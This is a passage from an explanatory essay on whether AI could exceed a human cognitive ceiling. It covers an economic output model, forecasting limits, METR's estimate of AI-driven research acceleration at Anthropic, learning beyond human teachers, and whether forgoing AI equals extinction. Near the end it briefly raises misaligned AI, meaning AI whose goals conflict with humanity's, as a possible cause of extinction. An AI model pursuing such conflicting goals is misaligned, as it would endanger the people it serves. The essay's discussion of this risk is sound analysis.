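where P is the output of physical work, I is the output of mental work, and τ is the weight on the physical part. The number p says how easily one can replace the other. (They write it as the Greek letter rho.) If p is below zero, the two are complements, like cars and roads, and having more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

The next table shows what happens to output when mental work increases and physical work doesn't. P and I both start at 1. The first two columns use the authors' main value of p, about −0.67, and the last uses 0.25, which they use to show what happens if physical and mental work can easily replace each other:

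| Mental work | Complements, τ = 0.2 | Complements, τ = 0.35 | Substitutes, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 487 |
| Unlimited | 11.2 | 4.8 | Unlimited |

The result depends almost entirely on whether p is above or below zero. Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has measured p directly. They borrowed their value from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines are more like physical work and workers more like mental work. They chose the main value of τ for illustration. Even with complements, where output saturates, the effect can be large, since unlimited intelligence multiplies output elevenfold in the first column.

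Their other evidence is suggestive but weak. Among the very highest earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. But pay also depends on luck and taste, and the differences in ability between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and advanced AI. They also cite a Danish study in which chatbots saved workers only about 3% of their time, but those chatbots were far less capable than the AI of late 2026, which does research.

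The best reply is that physical work won't stay fixed, because AI researchers could design better robots, materials and power stations, which would raise P as well as I. Kording and Marinescu don't model innovation explicitly, and they think robots will improve much more slowly than software. Trammell and Korinek argue that wages will eventually rise enough to make even expensive robots worth building, as long as robots can do the work at all. They also doubt that natural resources will stop growth soon, since humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. Saturation therefore describes the years before robots catch up well, but it gives little reason to expect a permanent limit.

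### Tasks where people may already be near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people already do many tasks almost as well as possible. One of their examples is forecasting elections. Much of the outcome depends on chance and on events that haven't happened yet, so even a perfect mind would often be wrong. If the best possible forecaster were right 80% of the time and a good human team 77%, superhuman AI could improve on the team's accuracy by only three percentage points.

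On this view, AI has almost the same ceiling as people in such tasks, so the limit isn't specifically human. AI could still do the work more cheaply, but it wouldn't produce technology that people couldn't eventually have developed without it.

People have difficulty knowing whether they are near a limit until something better than them exists. Go professionals had no way to measure how far their moves fell short until there were superhuman programs. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that people are near the limit on tasks dominated by chance. Invention seems different, because an inventor only has to find one design that works, rather than predict what the world will do.

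### What METR measured at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up real research. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

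METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders also can't check the whole case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

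Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Thorstad's expectation, at least in one field in the near future. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Thorstad warns against extrapolating compounding trends, and a year or so of acceleration can't show how long it will last.

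METR measured progress in AI, not in technology as a whole. AI researchers can run many of their experiments on computers and score the results automatically, whereas someone developing a battery has to build it and wait for it to wear out. A doubling in the pace of progress on a set of AI tests also does not imply that productivity in the wider economy will grow twice as fast.

The tests also leave out much of what makes a good researcher. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did badly when METR gave them some tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did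 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's estimate doesn't separate the amount of work AI does from the quality of its ideas, which is the estimate's most important gap for the question of a human ceiling. Anthropic may be moving faster because AI does a lot of ordinary work quickly, or because AI has ideas that Anthropic's researchers would have missed. Only the second explanation would be evidence that the researchers had been near a cognitive limit.

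### Whether AI trained on human work inherits a human limit

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so it might seem that they could at best match human ability. Thorstad makes a similar point about training an AI on the whole Library of Congress, arguing that humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it.

But no person has read the whole library. A system that had could connect results from fields whose specialists never meet.

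A system can also be more reliable than the people it learns from if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine experts each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The majority will be right about 73% of the time, and with 101 such experts, about 98% of the time. A model that learned the experts' most common answer would be right more often than any one of them. Learning the most common answer doesn't help when the experts all make the same mistake. For example, a model trained only on the writings of mathematicians who believed the Jacobian conjecture would have learned to call it true.

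A system needs to learn from something other than human opinion to correct mistakes that people share. AlphaGo Zero learned from the results of its own games. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer regardless of who proposed it, so models can keep learning after they surpass their teachers. Newsroom America notes that this kind of training is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

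AI probably inherits human limits mainly where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. In practical subjects such as medicine and engineering, experiments can eventually show which answers are good, but they take time. Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that AI research will eventually be limited by how quickly it can get information from the real economy. Its pace would then depend on economic growth rather than growth in computing.

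### Whether forgoing AI would be as bad as extinction

Belief in a human ceiling can lead to the conclusion that refusing to build advanced AI would be a disaster on the scale of extinction. In an argument from 2025, technology stagnates permanently without advanced AI. Humanity survives for another 100,000 years, living much as it does now, until a supervolcano or an asteroid kills everyone. It never settles other planets or escapes scarcity, so it achieves perhaps a billionth of what it could have. If the value of the future depends on how many people live good lives in it, losing all but a billionth of that value is almost as bad as losing everything.

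The premise that progress would stop is the weakest part of the argument. A shortage of researchers can't easily support it, because the human population has to remain stable to last 100,000 years. If it kept falling by 1% a year from 8.2 billion, humanity would die out in about 2,300 years. If the number of researchers is stable, technology never levels off in the idea-production equation. With the numbers used here, it would reach about 14 times today's level after 100,000 years. Progress would be extremely slow but would continue, and nobody knows whether it would be enough to settle other planets.

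The argument therefore works only if there is a physical or cognitive limit, and a physical one would stop AI too. So it depends on people reaching a cognitive ceiling before they can protect themselves from natural disasters or leave the Earth. Some of that protection may already be possible. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, without advanced AI. Supervolcanoes and interstellar travel are much harder problems, so people could still reach the ceiling before solving them.

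The argument also depends on AI being likely to deliver the good future. It includes the possibility that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, could cause extinction. If building AI soon carried a substantial risk of extinction, giving up AI permanently and building it immediately could both be terrible choices.

Waiting is a third choice, and for people who care mainly about the very long term it is cheap. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 100 years costs about one ten-millionth of the future. By the argument's own reasoning, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million. (It would cost people alive today far more, because some of them would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.)

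However, a delay could turn into a permanent ban. If there were a 1% chance of that, and a ban would lose almost everything, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point to be worth it. People might disagree sharply about whether a delay could do that. A shrinking population would also make a long delay riskier, since a smaller society might lose the ability to build advanced chips.

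Unlike extinction, a ban could be reversed, even if its supporters meant it to be permanent. People would know that AI research had worked, and if their society were visibly stagnating, they would have a strong motive to try it again. The loss would be permanent only if every later generation kept refusing, which Bostrom thought unlikely.
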